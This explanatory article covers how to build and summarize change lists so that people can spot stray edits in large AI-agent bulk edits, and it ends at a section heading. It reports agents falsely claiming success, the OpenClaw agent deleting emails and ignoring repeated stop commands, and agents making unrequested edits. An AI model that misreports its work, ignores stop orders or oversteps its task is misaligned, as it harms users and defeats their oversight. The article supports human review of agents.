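# Summarizing bulk edits across hundreds of records, files or messages

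## Bulk edits, stray edits and two worked examples

A bulk edit is one task that changes many records, files or messages, usually by applying a single instruction to all of them. Bulk edits such as find-and-replace across a manuscript, or a database command that adds 5% to every price, are much older than language models. The instruction for these older edits had to be an exact condition that a program could test. An AI agent (a language model that operates other software, such as a mail program or a customer database) accepts looser instructions. To "archive the newsletters and label the supplier mail", the agent has to judge every message. It makes thousands of these judgements in one task, often while the person who assigned it is busy elsewhere.

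An edit is a single change, and a complete description of it gives the item, the field or action, the value before and the value after. The change list is a machine-readable list of all the edits in a task. Every summary of a bulk edit starts from this list, whether the summary consists of totals, groups of similar edits, a rule that reproduces most of the edits, distributions before and after, a sample, a check against fixed rules or a ranking of the most unusual rows.

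A stray edit, or stray, is an edit that the person who gave the task did not want, among many that they did. An edit that should have happened and did not also counts. Software can sort and condense the change list, but the list doesn't record what the person wanted, so software cannot reliably tell which edit is wrong and somebody has to look. The practical test of any summary is therefore whether it lets a person notice a single wrong edit among thousands.

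That person would need about five and a half hours to read the whole change list, at five seconds for each of the 4,000 edits, and readers are rarely as attentive at row 3,000 as they were at row 30. The list also leaves out any message that the agent should have changed but didn't, because it contains only edits.

The agent's own closing sentence, "4,000 messages updated", is at the other extreme. It takes a second to read and may be accurate, but it would be just as accurate if one of the 4,000 updates were a deletion. Such a sentence is also sometimes false. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, including email and payments, and compared each agent's final message with the state of the databases. Even in the version of the tasks with no planted trouble, 81% of failed runs, averaged over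 the models, ended with a message that claimed success. The share ranged from 45% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98% for one of the small Qwen models.

### The mail example

For example, the owner of a mailbox with 5,000 messages might tell an agent to archive newsletters and label supplier mail "Suppliers". The agent changes 4,000 messages, archiving 2,600 and labeling 1,400, and leaves the other 1,000 alone. If exactly one thing goes wrong, it can happen in four ways, which are easier to consider one at a time.

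Suppose the agent deletes one newsletter instead of archiving it. This stray edit is an odd action, meaning that its type differs from the rest. The owner never asked for any deletions, so anyone can see the problem without knowing anything about the newsletter.

Or suppose that one of the 2,600 archived messages is a letter from the owner's lawyer. This is a wrong target, because the agent archived a message that it should have left alone. The edit, from inbox to archive, is identical to the 2,599 correct ones. Only the sender, subject or text distinguishes it, so a summary that omits those details cannot reveal the mistake.

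In the third version, the agent labels a supplier's message "Personal". It picks the right item and field but writes the wrong content, so the stray edit is a wrong value.

Finally, the agent may overlook one supplier message and leave it unlabelled among the 1,000 untouched messages. This is a missed record, so there is no edit to inspect.

| Version of the run | Archived | Labelled "Suppliers" | Other edits | Untouched |
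|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stray | 2,600 | 1,400 | none | 1,000 |
| Odd action | 2,599 | 1,400 | 1 deleted | 1,000 |
| Wrong target | 2,600 | 1,400 | none | 1,000 |
| Wrong value | 2,600 | 1,399 | 1 labelled "Personal" | 1,000 |
| Missed record | 2,600 | 1,400 | none | 1,000 |

The agent changed 4,000 messages in all five versions, so the closing sentence is the same every time. Counts by action are more informative, because the deletion and the "Personal" label each get their own entry. But the lawyer's letter and the overlooked supplier leave the counts the same as in the clean run. An owner who knew that the mailbox held 1,401 supplier messages would notice the shortfall, but few people know that kind of detail about their inbox.

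An agent that stops early misses all the remaining records. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office mail tasks, gives an example of incomplete work in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to triage an inbox in a set order. Its final answer was "Let me continue getting all inbox messages:" and it never reported how many messages it had handled.

### The fee example

Mail edits mostly change categories, but many bulk edits change numbers, so a second example is needed. A company has 1,200 customer accounts with fees between 200 and 5,000, averaging 1,000, and tells an agent to raise every fee by 5%. The agent does so for 1,199 accounts but raises the remaining fee from 1,000 to 1,500 instead of 1,050.

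This is another wrong value, and a serious one for the customer, whose fee rises by 50% and is 450 higher than intended. It barely affects the total or the average. The fees should now add up to 1,260,000 but add up to 1,260,450. The average is 1,050.375, which most reports would round to the expected 1,050. A fee of 1,500 doesn't look strange either, since correct new fees run from 210 to 5,250. The error becomes obvious only when the old and new values for the same account are shown side by side.

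### The chance that somebody notices

For a person to notice a stray by reading a summary, two things have to happen. The summary has to show the stray, and the reader has to see it there. So:

chance noticed = chance that the summary shows it × chance that the reader sees it once shown

"Shows" needs a strict meaning, or almost any summary would pass. A summary shows a stray if a reader who took in every word and remembered what they had asked for could tell that something was wrong. "4,000 messages updated" shows none of the four mail strays. A full change list with senders and subjects shows the deletion, the lawyer's letter and the "Personal" label, but not the missed record. Without the senders and subjects, the list doesn't show the lawyer's letter either.

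Because the two chances multiply, a summary that omits a good deal can still work better than one that omits nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader of the full list has a 30% chance of spotting the lawyer's letter. The full list always includes the letter, so the product is 1 × 0.3, or 30%. If a program instead picks out 40 suspicious edits, includes the letter half the time, and the reader spots it 90% of the time when it is there, the product is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, for a hundredth of the reading. With a worse program that includes the letter only one time in five, the result falls to 18%, and the full list is better if the reader has five and a half hours to read it. Shortening a summary usually makes a stray edit easier to spot but more likely to be left out. Which effect is larger depends on the method and on the kind of stray.

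### The OpenClaw case

A widely reported accident in February 2026 shows how fast a bulk edit can happen. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that she ran on a Mac mini. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model can only take in so much text at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

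The agent then began deleting emails. Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, describes a screenshot of the agent saying it will trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She ran to the computer and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, stopped it by killing all the processes.

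Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 messages from Yue's primary inbox, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted her entire inbox. Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, give no number. The agent had probably deleted just over 200 messages, with "entire inbox" loosely describing what it was on course to delete. The command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and the keep list, so it didn't cover the whole inbox.

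Yue's case illustrates the scale and speed of bulk edits, rather than a bad summary. She had asked for a list of suggestions to approve, and the agent lost the instruction that would have made it stop and wait for her. She also didn't have to find a stray edit among many good ones, because she wanted none of the deletions and knew about them within minutes.

Reported accidents tend to be of this loud kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected reports of agents damaging files and found that, where the user's awareness was known, 83% had noticed at once, 10% noticed only later, and 8% remained unaware. These figures surely overstate how often users notice, since damage that nobody notices, such as a single letter from a lawyer being archived, rarely leads to a report.

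### How often agents change what nobody asked them to change

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much 19 models damaged real documents from 52 professional fields when making edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order in a fresh session. Flawless edits would restore the original, so any difference at the end was damage. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost or corrupted between 3% and 6% of the content after one round trip, and 25% on average after ten round trips, or 20 edits.

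Most round trips were nearly perfect, but a few lost ten points or more. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one.

Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption by counting the elements of each document (ingredients in a recipe, for example) before and after. Weaker models mostly dropped elements, while frontier models mostly kept them but got their content wrong. A summary that relies on before-and-after counts will show dropped elements but not wrong values, so as models improve, it may miss a larger share of the remaining damage.

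The 25% figure is probably too pessimistic for the mail and fee examples. In the main test, the models rewrote whole files for every edit, which could have introduced errors in any line, while an agent that archives a message doesn't have to rewrite its text. The researchers also left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and raising 1,200 fees by 5% is that kind of job. But four GPT models did six points worse on average when they had tools for reading files, writing them and running code.

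A narrower test comes closer to measuring stray edits. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) checked office files twice, once for the changes that the task required and once for everything that should have stayed the same. On 50 easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex made every required change, but eight files failed the second check, all because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On tasks of medium difficulty, 5 of the 49 Codex files with every required change still failed (10%), as did 8 of 45 (18%) from WorkBuddy, another office agent. The checks are automatic and no human panel reviewed them, so some failures may be differences that no user would mind.

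Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) compared unneeded edits by coding agents and human developers in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took successful patches by 18 models, removed each block of changed lines in turn and reran the task's tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a standard set of Python tasks, an average of 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks they could probe changed how the program behaved. Human developers' patches for the same problems were slightly worse, at about 14%. But tests miss some behaviour that developers intend. Under a stricter check that also compared behaviour with the developers' patch, agents did worse than developers by 4.5 points.

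Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, asked models to fix bugs for which the smallest correct patch was known. Telling the models to preserve the existing code cut unnecessary rewriting by about a third. Some overreach comes from the choice of tool. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), some scenarios offered both a global setting and a narrower tool that would have been enough. The four models tested changed the global setting in 43% of those scenarios, for instance by enlarging the text in every app when the user only needed to read one map.

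For tasks like the mail example, the closest figure again comes from Lia and Dipta, whose grader checked the databases and the log of every call. In runs with no planted trouble, 1.5% had an irreversible effect outside the task, and in 0.5% the agent tried to write to an app that the task did not need. The 1.5% is a lower bound on stray edits because it excludes reversible ones, such as a wrongly archived letter or a wrong label. It is also a rate per run, for runs of at most 70 steps. None of these studies counts stray edits per thousand edits in a bulk task, so we can only guess how the rate grows when one run contains 4,000 edits.

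## Building a complete list of changes and checking its totals

Software can build the change list for a bulk edit by comparing snapshots, which are copies of the data taken before and after the task, or by logging each action as the agent works. Each method misses things the other catches, and a stray edit missing from the list is also missing from every summary made from it.

### Comparing snapshots

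To compare two snapshots, a program needs a key, an identifier that is unique to each item and doesn't change. In the mail example, the program exports the identifier, folder and labels of all 5,000 messages before and after the task, then pairs the rows by identifier. If the values in a pair differ, the message was changed. A row found only in the earlier snapshot is a deletion, and a row found only in the later one is a new message. Pairing by position fails if the data is re-sorted between snapshots, and pairing by name fails when two customers share a name.

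Sometimes the key itself changes. If a program identifies files by their location, an agent that renames 300 photos seems to have deleted 300 files and created 300 others, and one real deletion would be easy to overlook among them. In Microsoft's database SQL Server, a change to a row's unique identifier likewise appears as a deletion followed by an insertion, according to *cdc.fn_cdc_get_net_changes_&lt;capture_instance&gt; (Transact-SQL)*. For files, a second pass that matches seemingly deleted files to seemingly new ones with identical contents removes most of these false alarms.

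Comparing snapshots shows changes to the copied fields regardless of who made them. If a colleague corrects a customer's fee while the agent is working, the correction is listed among the agent's edits. The comparison also shows only the net effect of repeated edits, which is usually what a reader wants. If the agent labels a message "Personal" and then corrects it to "Suppliers", only the final label matters. But an action can have consequences even if it is later reversed. If the agent closes a customer's account and reopens it a minute later, the two snapshots will be identical, although the customer may have received a closing notice.

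SQL Server offers both views of its change records. According to Microsoft's *cdc.fn_cdc_get_all_changes_&lt;capture_instance&gt; (Transact-SQL)*, the full version returns every change separately and can give an update two rows, one with the old values and one with the new. The net version returns one row per changed record, with its final contents, and omits any record that was added and then deleted in the same period. For the fee example, it would return the 1,500 but not the earlier 1,000. The net version also has a faster mode that gives insertions and updates the same code, so they can't be counted separately.

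### Logging actions

A log lists repeated edits separately and leaves out other people's changes. But it records what the agent requested, which can differ from what changed. For example, adding a label to a message that already has it produces a log entry but no edit. A request can also trigger further changes that the log doesn't contain, and an agent that writes and runs its own script may bypass the log. The software that executes the actions should write the log, rather than the model writing it from memory, because agents in Lia and Dipta's tests often claimed success after failing.

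Whichever method produces the list, each entry needs the item's key, the field or action, the old and new values, the time and the outcome. It also needs details that let a person recognise the item, such as a sender and subject. Old values are easy to lose. A request to set a fee to 1,500 doesn't contain the previous fee, so the software has to read the record before changing it.

The snapshots and the log can be checked against each other. A change that appears in the snapshots but not in the log came from somebody else, a side effect or an unlogged route. A logged action with no matching change failed, had no effect or was later undone. Either kind of mismatch is worth checking before anyone relies on the totals.

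### Partial failure in Gmail and Salesforce

Bulk interfaces accept many edits in one request, and sometimes only some of them succeed. Gmail returns almost no information about which ones did. According to Google's *Method*, the reference page for Gmail's bulk label change, one request can add or remove the same labels on up to 1,000 messages, and a successful request gets an empty response. Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label, so the agent in the mail example needs three requests for the 2,600 newsletters and two for the 1,400 supplier messages, and it receives five empty responses for 4,000 edits.

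Hazik, in a guide on the website of the email software company Nylas, writes that this call is "best-effort rather than atomic", so part of a batch may go through when the rest fails. Google's page doesn't mention this, and a vendor's guide is weak evidence, but reading the messages back afterwards shows whether they all changed. Bulk deletion needs the same check. The client documentation in Debian's *Gmail API . users . messages* says the deletion call doesn't guarantee that the messages still existed, or ever had, so the number of identifiers sent may exceed the number of messages deleted. Changing messages one at a time is slower, but Google returns each changed message.

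Salesforce, a widely used customer database, returns much more. Its *Get Information About an Ingest Job* lists counts of processed and failed records, and explains that a job marked "Failed" keeps the changes that succeeded. In the fee example, an agent that responds to "Failed" by adding 5% to the current fees again will raise some fees twice, taking a fee of 1,000 to 1,102.50.

After the job, the agent can download three files. The first contains the rows that succeeded (Salesforce, *Get Job Successful Record Results*). The second contains the rows that failed, with an error message for each. The third contains rows that Salesforce never processed, for instance because the job was interrupted. Salesforce's *Get Job Unprocessed Record Results* warns against confusing these with failed rows, which Salesforce did process. Suppose 1,120 of the 1,200 fee changes succeed, 30 fail and 50 are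 never processed. The processed count is then 1,150, and a report that gives this as the number of fees raised is 30 too high.

Even these files have gaps. They repeat the data the agent submitted, so they contain the new fee but not the old one unless the agent included it. Salesforce's *Get Job Failed Record Results* adds that rows may come back in a different order, which again makes a key necessary, and that Salesforce records no results for batches over the daily allowance. The files also omit side effects. Many companies use triggers, small programs that run whenever a record changes and may alter other records. The job information includes the time spent on triggers and related processes, and if it is above zero, somebody should check what else changed.

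### Totals that must add up

With the list in hand, a program can check whether it accounts for every item. It needs six counts:

- In scope: all the items that the task covered.
- Matched: items to which the agent decided that the instruction applied.
- Changed: matched items that now have a different value.
- Skipped: matched items that needed no change, such as a message that already had the right label.
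- Failed: matched items that the agent tried and failed to change.
- Untouched: items that the agent examined and left alone because the instruction didn't apply.

These have to satisfy two equations:

matched = changed + skipped + failed

in scope = matched + untouched

In the version of the mail example where no messages were skipped or failed, the agent matched and changed 4,000 messages. Those and the other 1,000 add up to the full 5,000. Similarly, Salesforce treats a job as complete when its completed and failed batches add up to the total number of batches.

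The equations can't reveal missing messages if the program calculates one of the counts by subtraction. Suppose the agent stops after 2,000 of 5,000 messages, having changed 1,600 and left 400 alone. If the program calculates "untouched" as 5,000 minus 1,600, it gets 3,400 and the totals balance. If it instead counts only the messages the agent examined, it gets 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, which leaves 3,000 unaccounted for. The program should also get the number of items in scope from the mailbox before the run, not from the agent.

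Reconciling totals are good at exposing such large gaps. A single stray is harder, since all four versions of the mail example satisfy both equations. More detailed counts expose some of the strays:

| Stray | Changed, by action | Changed, by action and new value | "Suppliers" labels against an independent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd action | 1 deletion appears | 1 deletion appears | 1,400 against 1,400 |
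| Wrong target | no sign | no sign | 1,400 against 1,400 |
| Wrong value | no sign | 1 "Personal" label appears | 1,399 against 1,400 |
| Missed record | no sign | no sign | 1,400 against 1,401 |

Counting each action separately is enough to expose the deletion but not the "Personal" label, because both it and "Suppliers" count as labelling.

Only a count of supplier messages from outside the task would reveal the missed record. The owner's accounting software might hold the suppliers' addresses, and a search for mail from those addresses might find 1,401 messages. Asking the agent for the count doesn't help, because it would leave out the same message again. Real searches are less exact, because some suppliers also send newsletters and others write from private addresses. The search might then return 1,430 messages, and a difference of 30 would hide the missed message.

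It is better to compare the identifiers themselves. The program can list every message from a supplier's address that lacks the label, and the owner can read 30 subject lines in a few minutes. Comparing identifiers also catches errors that cancel out in the totals. A reliable count of newsletters would be enough to detect the lawyer's letter, because the agent archived 2,600 messages and the mailbox held only 2,599 newsletters. But if the agent had also missed one newsletter, the totals would match, and only comparing identifiers would uncover the two mistakes.

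When the edits change numbers, the instruction sometimes determines the new total in advance. The 5% rise does this for the fees, so the excess of 450 shows up as a mismatch. Rounding every fee to a whole unit would typically shift the sum by about 10, so the error still stands out if somebody compares the exact figures. The mismatch proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the account.

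### Why a program should do the counting

A short database query counts the rows in a change list exactly, while a language model that reads and counts them is often wrong. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long collections of short texts, such as phone messages that were either spam or not, with questions such as how many belonged to one class. GPT-5's score fell from 86 out of 100 on inputs of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to 46 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62. At 50 tokens a row, the 4,000 edits in the mail example would come to 200,000 tokens. The scoring was also lenient for this purpose, since a number that was off by one still earned three quarters of the credit, even though a single stray deletion changes a count by one.

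Totaling a change list can be hard even though every row already states the action. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct class of every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in collecting and adding up. Some of the lost points came from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%. An owner is more likely to notice a missing total than a wrong one, which looks like any other number.

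Newer models may do better, though *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) found a similar decline for GPT-5.4, from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000, on 30 questions per length. Models have become much better at counting short lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one test, the older Qwen 2.5 32B always counted ten items correctly but counted eleven correctly only 5% of the time. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that all but the smallest of the newer Qwen3.5 models counted up to 20 items almost without error.

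*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting records scattered through a longer text. Reasoning step by step helped considerably, but accuracy still fell as the text grew, and the test used at most 20 records, far fewer than 4,000. As a simple approximation, the paper suggests that a model that mishandles each record with probability γ will count N records correctly with probability (1 − γ)^N. If γ is one in a thousand, the chance of counting 4,000 records correctly is about 2%.

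Models do much better when a program computes the totals for them. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that required counting and then reasoning about the result. Gemma 4 answered all 3,969 correctly when given exact computed counts, and 99.2% when given compact approximate counts. On a matched set of 174 questions, reading the full text directly scored 56 points lower than using the approximate counts. Letting a model write code helps less when it must still interpret raw text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on Oolong questions by reading and 72% as a coding agent. A change list needs no such interpretation, so the agent can run the query and the software can copy the result into the summary.

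## Grouping edits by kind

A total becomes a group when the reader can open it and look at the edits behind it. The simplest method puts two edits together if they changed the same field from the same old value to the same new value. A database can do this for thousands of rows with one short query. Suppose all four strays happen in a single run of the mail example, so that the agent makes 4,001 edits and leaves 999 messages alone. The summary is then four lines long:

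| Field | Old value | New value | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Inbox | Archive | 2,600 |
| Label | none | Suppliers | 1,399 |
| Folder | Inbox | Trash | 1 |
| Label | none | Personal | 1 |

The deletion and the "Personal" label are each in a group of one, and an owner who asked for neither will probably spot them at once. The lawyer's letter is one of the 2,600 edits in the first line. The owner could open that group and find it, but reading 2,600 subject lines at five seconds each would take more than three and a half hours. The overlooked supplier message isn't in any group.

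Including the old value adds little length and sometimes shows that the agent changed the wrong item. If the agent had archived a message from a folder called "Tax 2025", grouping by new value alone would put that message among the newsletters. Grouping by both old and new values would list it on its own line.

Numbers need some preparation before they can be grouped. The 1,200 fees start from many different values, so grouping by exact old and new values could produce hundreds of small groups, and the rise from 1,000 to 1,500 would be just one of them. Grouping by percentage change puts 1,199 edits in a 5% group and one in a 50% group. If the company rounds its fees to whole units, the percentages vary by up to a quarter of a point, so the program should group by range, such as 4.5% to 5.5%. Somebody has to choose percentage change as the measure, unless the program infers a rule from the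 edits.

Google Drive groups edits by new value when Gemini, Google's AI model, suggests a folder for each loose file. According to Google's *Organize my files in Drive now generally available* (2026), the suggestions appear in two sections, one for moves to existing folders and one for new folders that would hold related files, and users can review them before anything moves. Users can also change the grouping, for instance by typing an instruction, according to Google's *Let Gemini organize your files*.

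Grouping by destination makes some mistakes easier to see. If Gemini suggests moving a tax return to a recipe folder, the tax return appears next to recipes, where it looks out of place. In a list sorted by date, it might appear between two bank statements and look normal. But Android Authority reports that Drive automatically selects files that can go into an existing folder, so a user who approves the moves without reading the names would also approve moving the tax return. A file that Gemini wrongly leaves where it is presumably appears in neither section.

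### Grouping text by its pattern

Names, addresses and phone numbers rarely repeat, so grouping them by exact value puts almost every edit in its own group. A program can group them by the form of the text instead. *CLX* (Jin, Cafarella and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this for columns of messy data. The tool splits each entry into runs of similar characters and records the type and length of each run. "Bob123@gmail.com" becomes one capital, two lower-case letters, three digits, an at sign, five lower-case letters, a full stop and three lower-case letters. Entries with the same sequence form a group.

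These patterns are so specific that "bob@gmail.com" and "anna@gmail.com" have different ones. The tool therefore merges patterns in three rounds. It first ignores exact lengths, then ignores capitalization, and finally treats letters, digits, hyphens and underscores as one type. The reader starts with the broadest patterns and can open each one to see the narrower ones inside.

The same method works for the new values in a bulk edit. Suppose an agent rewrites 10,000 phone numbers in the form "(734) 645-8397". If every edit succeeds, all the numbers end up with the same pattern. Jin and colleagues describe a failure by FlashFill, an Excel feature that infers a transformation from the user's examples. It turned "+1 724-285-5210" into "(1) 724-285", which would be in a group by itself.

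Grouping every value in the column, instead of only the edits, also exposes some missed records. A phone number that the agent skipped would still have its old pattern and would appear in a separate group. This works because every number should end up in the same form. It wouldn't expose the overlooked supplier message, which would be grouped with hundreds of messages that are correctly unlabelled.

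However, a wrong value in the right form remains hidden. If the agent swaps the last two digits of a phone number, the pattern stays the same. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may similarly put dates that start with the month in the same group as dates that start with the day.

In a test of whether patterns reduce the work of checking, nine computer science students put phone numbers from a real list of food and drink outlets into one format. They worked with 10, 100 or 300 numbers, using CLX, FlashFill or a tool in which they wrote the replacement patterns themselves. From the smallest set to the largest, checking time grew by a factor of 1.3 with CLX and 11.4 with FlashFill. With 300 numbers, FlashFill users took almost five times as long overall as CLX users.

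FlashFill users slowed down as they got close to a perfect result because they had to search the whole column for the remaining mistakes, which became harder to find as they became fewer. CLX users only had to check the patterns, which increased from two to six while the rows increased thirtyfold. Grouping is useful for bulk edits mainly because the work of checking them can depend on the number of kinds of edit instead of the number of edits.

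The growth factors are rough because the nine students were spread over three tools and three sizes, so each figure is based on very few people. CLX's advantage also depends on the data. In a second test, the students did three other tasks, each with a different tool. CLX was about 70% faster than FlashFill for ten names and 60% faster for 100 phone numbers, but 40% slower for ten addresses in varied formats.

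The students then predicted what each tool would do with new inputs. They got almost all the answers right after using CLX but only about half after using FlashFill. CLX displays its replacement rules, which probably helped more with these questions than the groups did. The researchers didn't plant a single wrong value of the right form in either test to see whether anyone would notice it.

### Grouping by many features

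Only features of the message itself can separate the lawyer's letter from the newsletters. In 2004, Miller and Marshall, in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, described a text editor that groups search matches by many features at once. Ordinary find-and-replace makes the user either confirm every match or replace them all blindly. Replacing them all can produce words like "eLabourated", which once appeared in a Wall Street Journal article. Their editor forms groups in three steps:

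1. It generates features, which are yes/no questions about each match. Some combine a library of patterns, such as numbers, parts of speech and web-page tags, with one of seven relations, such as "just before" or "in". Others come from the text itself, for example a beginning that at least half the matches share.
2. It drops any feature that all the matches have, since this can't distinguish them.
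3. It puts matches with identical answers to all the remaining questions in the same group. A single different answer is enough to separate two matches.

Marshall's (2003) master's thesis, also titled *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, gives an example from an exam timetable. One row contains "M Mohr Johnson M 12/16", where the first M is part of an instructor's name and the M before the date is short for Monday. The editor can tell them apart by a feature such as "just before a number", which is true only of the Monday M.

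For the mail example, a program could compare features of the archived messages:

| Archived message | Has an unsubscribe link | Sender is in the address book | Has an attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter A | yes | no | no |
| Newsletter B | yes | no | no |
| Newsletter C | yes | no | yes |
| Lawyer's letter | no | yes | yes |

All four messages came from the inbox, so the program would drop that feature. Newsletters A and B have identical answers, so they form a group. The lawyer's letter is now in a group by itself, which is what the owner needs, but so is newsletter C, only because it has an attachment.

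Newsletter C illustrates a tradeoff between large groups and uniform groups. In a uniform group, the user wants either all of the edits or none of them, so one decision covers the group. Adding features makes groups more uniform but also smaller. With k yes/no features, there can be up to 2^k groups, so twelve features allow up to 4,096, which is more than the number of edits in the mail example.

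Real features overlap, so the number of groups is usually much lower, but the main group can still shrink quickly as features are added. Suppose each feature picks out a random 1% of the correct edits. Ten features leave about 90% of the correct edits in the main group, and 50 features leave 0.99^50, or about 61%. Nearly 1,600 of the 4,000 edits would then be outside the main group, and the reader would have to find the stray among them.

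Miller and Marshall preferred small, uniform groups, because users have to go through a mixed group one match at a time. They decided against k-means, a common clustering method, partly because the user would have to specify the number of groups in advance. They also suggested giving features different weights, so that only the important ones divide groups. For mail, a good candidate for a heavy weight is whether the owner has ever replied to the sender. This would separate the lawyer's mail from almost every newsletter and keep most newsletters together, whether or not they had attachments.

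Some distinctions depend on meaning. In Miller and Marshall's example, the word "program" can refer to software or to a schedule of events. A language model could now make such distinctions for every item and provide the results as features. But if the agent archived the lawyer's letter because it mistook the letter for a newsletter, asking the same model whether each message is a newsletter might repeat the mistake. Features that ordinary software can read, such as the sender's address, don't have this problem.

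### The find-and-replace study

Miller and Marshall tested their editor on 16 people who were used to word processing. Each did four tasks, two with ordinary find-and-replace and two with groups:

- Calendar: change "M" to "Monday", but only in exam dates.
- Quote: replace question marks with apostrophes or quotation marks where needed.
- Figure: remove the asterisk after the word "figure", except in two formatting commands.
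- Labor: change "labor" to "labour", but leave "elaborate" and "laboratory" alone.

Participants said when they thought they had finished. If the text still contained errors, the experimenters told them so, but not where or how many, and the participants kept working until the text was correct. The times below include this extra work. The error rates are the share of participants whose first finished version had at least one error.

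| Task | Matches | Groups | Median time, ordinary | Median time, grouped | Errors, ordinary | Errors, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 97 | 11 | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Quote | 35 | 22 | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Figure | 55 | 25 | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Labor | 54 | 44 | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

Groups helped greatly with the calendar. Five of seven people made errors with ordinary find-and-replace, compared with one of eight with groups. The differences in time and errors were both statistically significant (p = 0.02), meaning that gaps this large would be unlikely if groups made no difference. The times probably understate the benefit, because Miller and Marshall left out one person who was still working with the ordinary interface after 30 minutes.

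The calendar task was also the best suited to grouping. The editor sorted 97 matches into 11 groups, four of which contained all 73 matches that needed changing. In the labor task, it sorted 54 matches into 44 groups, which left little to gain from grouping. Time and errors didn't differ significantly in that task, and the small improvements in the figure task weren't significant either.

Grouping significantly slowed the quote task (p = 0.03). People often had to read the whole sentence to choose between an apostrophe and a quotation mark, but the list of groups showed only a short piece of it. Selecting a match highlighted it in the document in the same colour as every other selected match, so most people had to scan the document to find it. An owner checking mail might have the same trouble if each row contained only a subject line such as "Your request".

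These tasks were easier than finding a single exception in a bulk edit. In the calendar task, about a quarter of the matches had to stay unchanged, so exceptions were common and often formed groups of their own. No task had just one exception among hundreds or thousands of matches. Grouping clearly improved accuracy in only one of the four tasks, and that result comes from 15 people.

In her thesis, Marshall reports an earlier study with 13 people, which also included a plain list of all matches in document order. The plain list averaged the fewest errors per document, at 9.8, compared with 44 for groups and 60 for ordinary find-and-replace. It also had the most error-free results. However, a few documents with very many errors dominated these averages, and the differences were far from significant.

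People took 134 seconds with the grouped display and 262 with the plain list, but the difference was significant only after Marshall removed four extreme times. Seeing all the matches together may therefore explain some of the accuracy people gain from grouping.

### How people read groups

Before the main study, Miller and Marshall tried several ways of describing a group. One design listed the features its members shared, such as "just before Punctuation" and "not just after Tag". People found these lists unreadable and couldn't use them to decide whether the group contained mistakes. Another design had a bar showing how typical each group was. Some people found the bar baffling, and others thought it just repeated the group's size.

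The researchers then tried closed groups with one member shown as an example. People opened every group anyway to check whether the other members were similar. Miller and Marshall concluded that the best description of a group is its members, and changed the editor to open all groups from the start. But the open groups looked like an ordinary list, and several people clicked the matches one by one instead of selecting whole groups.

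A reader can open every group when there are 97 matches, but with 4,000 edits that means reading the entire change list. A large group saves time only if the reader trusts it enough to skip most of it, and they will then probably miss the lawyer's letter. Checking a few rows from each group takes less reading but would usually miss a single letter among 2,600 messages.

A language model could write a much clearer heading than "just before Punctuation", but a heading like "2,600 newsletters archived" would be wrong about the lawyer's letter and would give the owner a reason not to look. "Inbox to archive, 2,600 messages" is less helpful but doesn't classify the messages. The software should probably use the plainer heading and list some senders and subjects under it.

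Marshall suspected that grouping helps partly by reordering the rows. In document order, a match that should stay unchanged may fall within a long run of matches to replace, where people easily replace it by accident. Grouping puts similar matches together, so people can accept many in a row and then skip many in a row. She wasn't sure whether people treated the groups as units or just as a sorted list. For a bulk edit, sorting the archived messages by sender would give some of the same benefit without clustering.

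People also wanted to make exceptions within a group. Nearly all the participants tried to select every correct match before pressing "Replace", and an early design that let them select only whole groups frustrated them. The owner of the mailbox would need to make an exception to accept 2,599 archived newsletters but reject the lawyer's letter.

### Groups as units of undo

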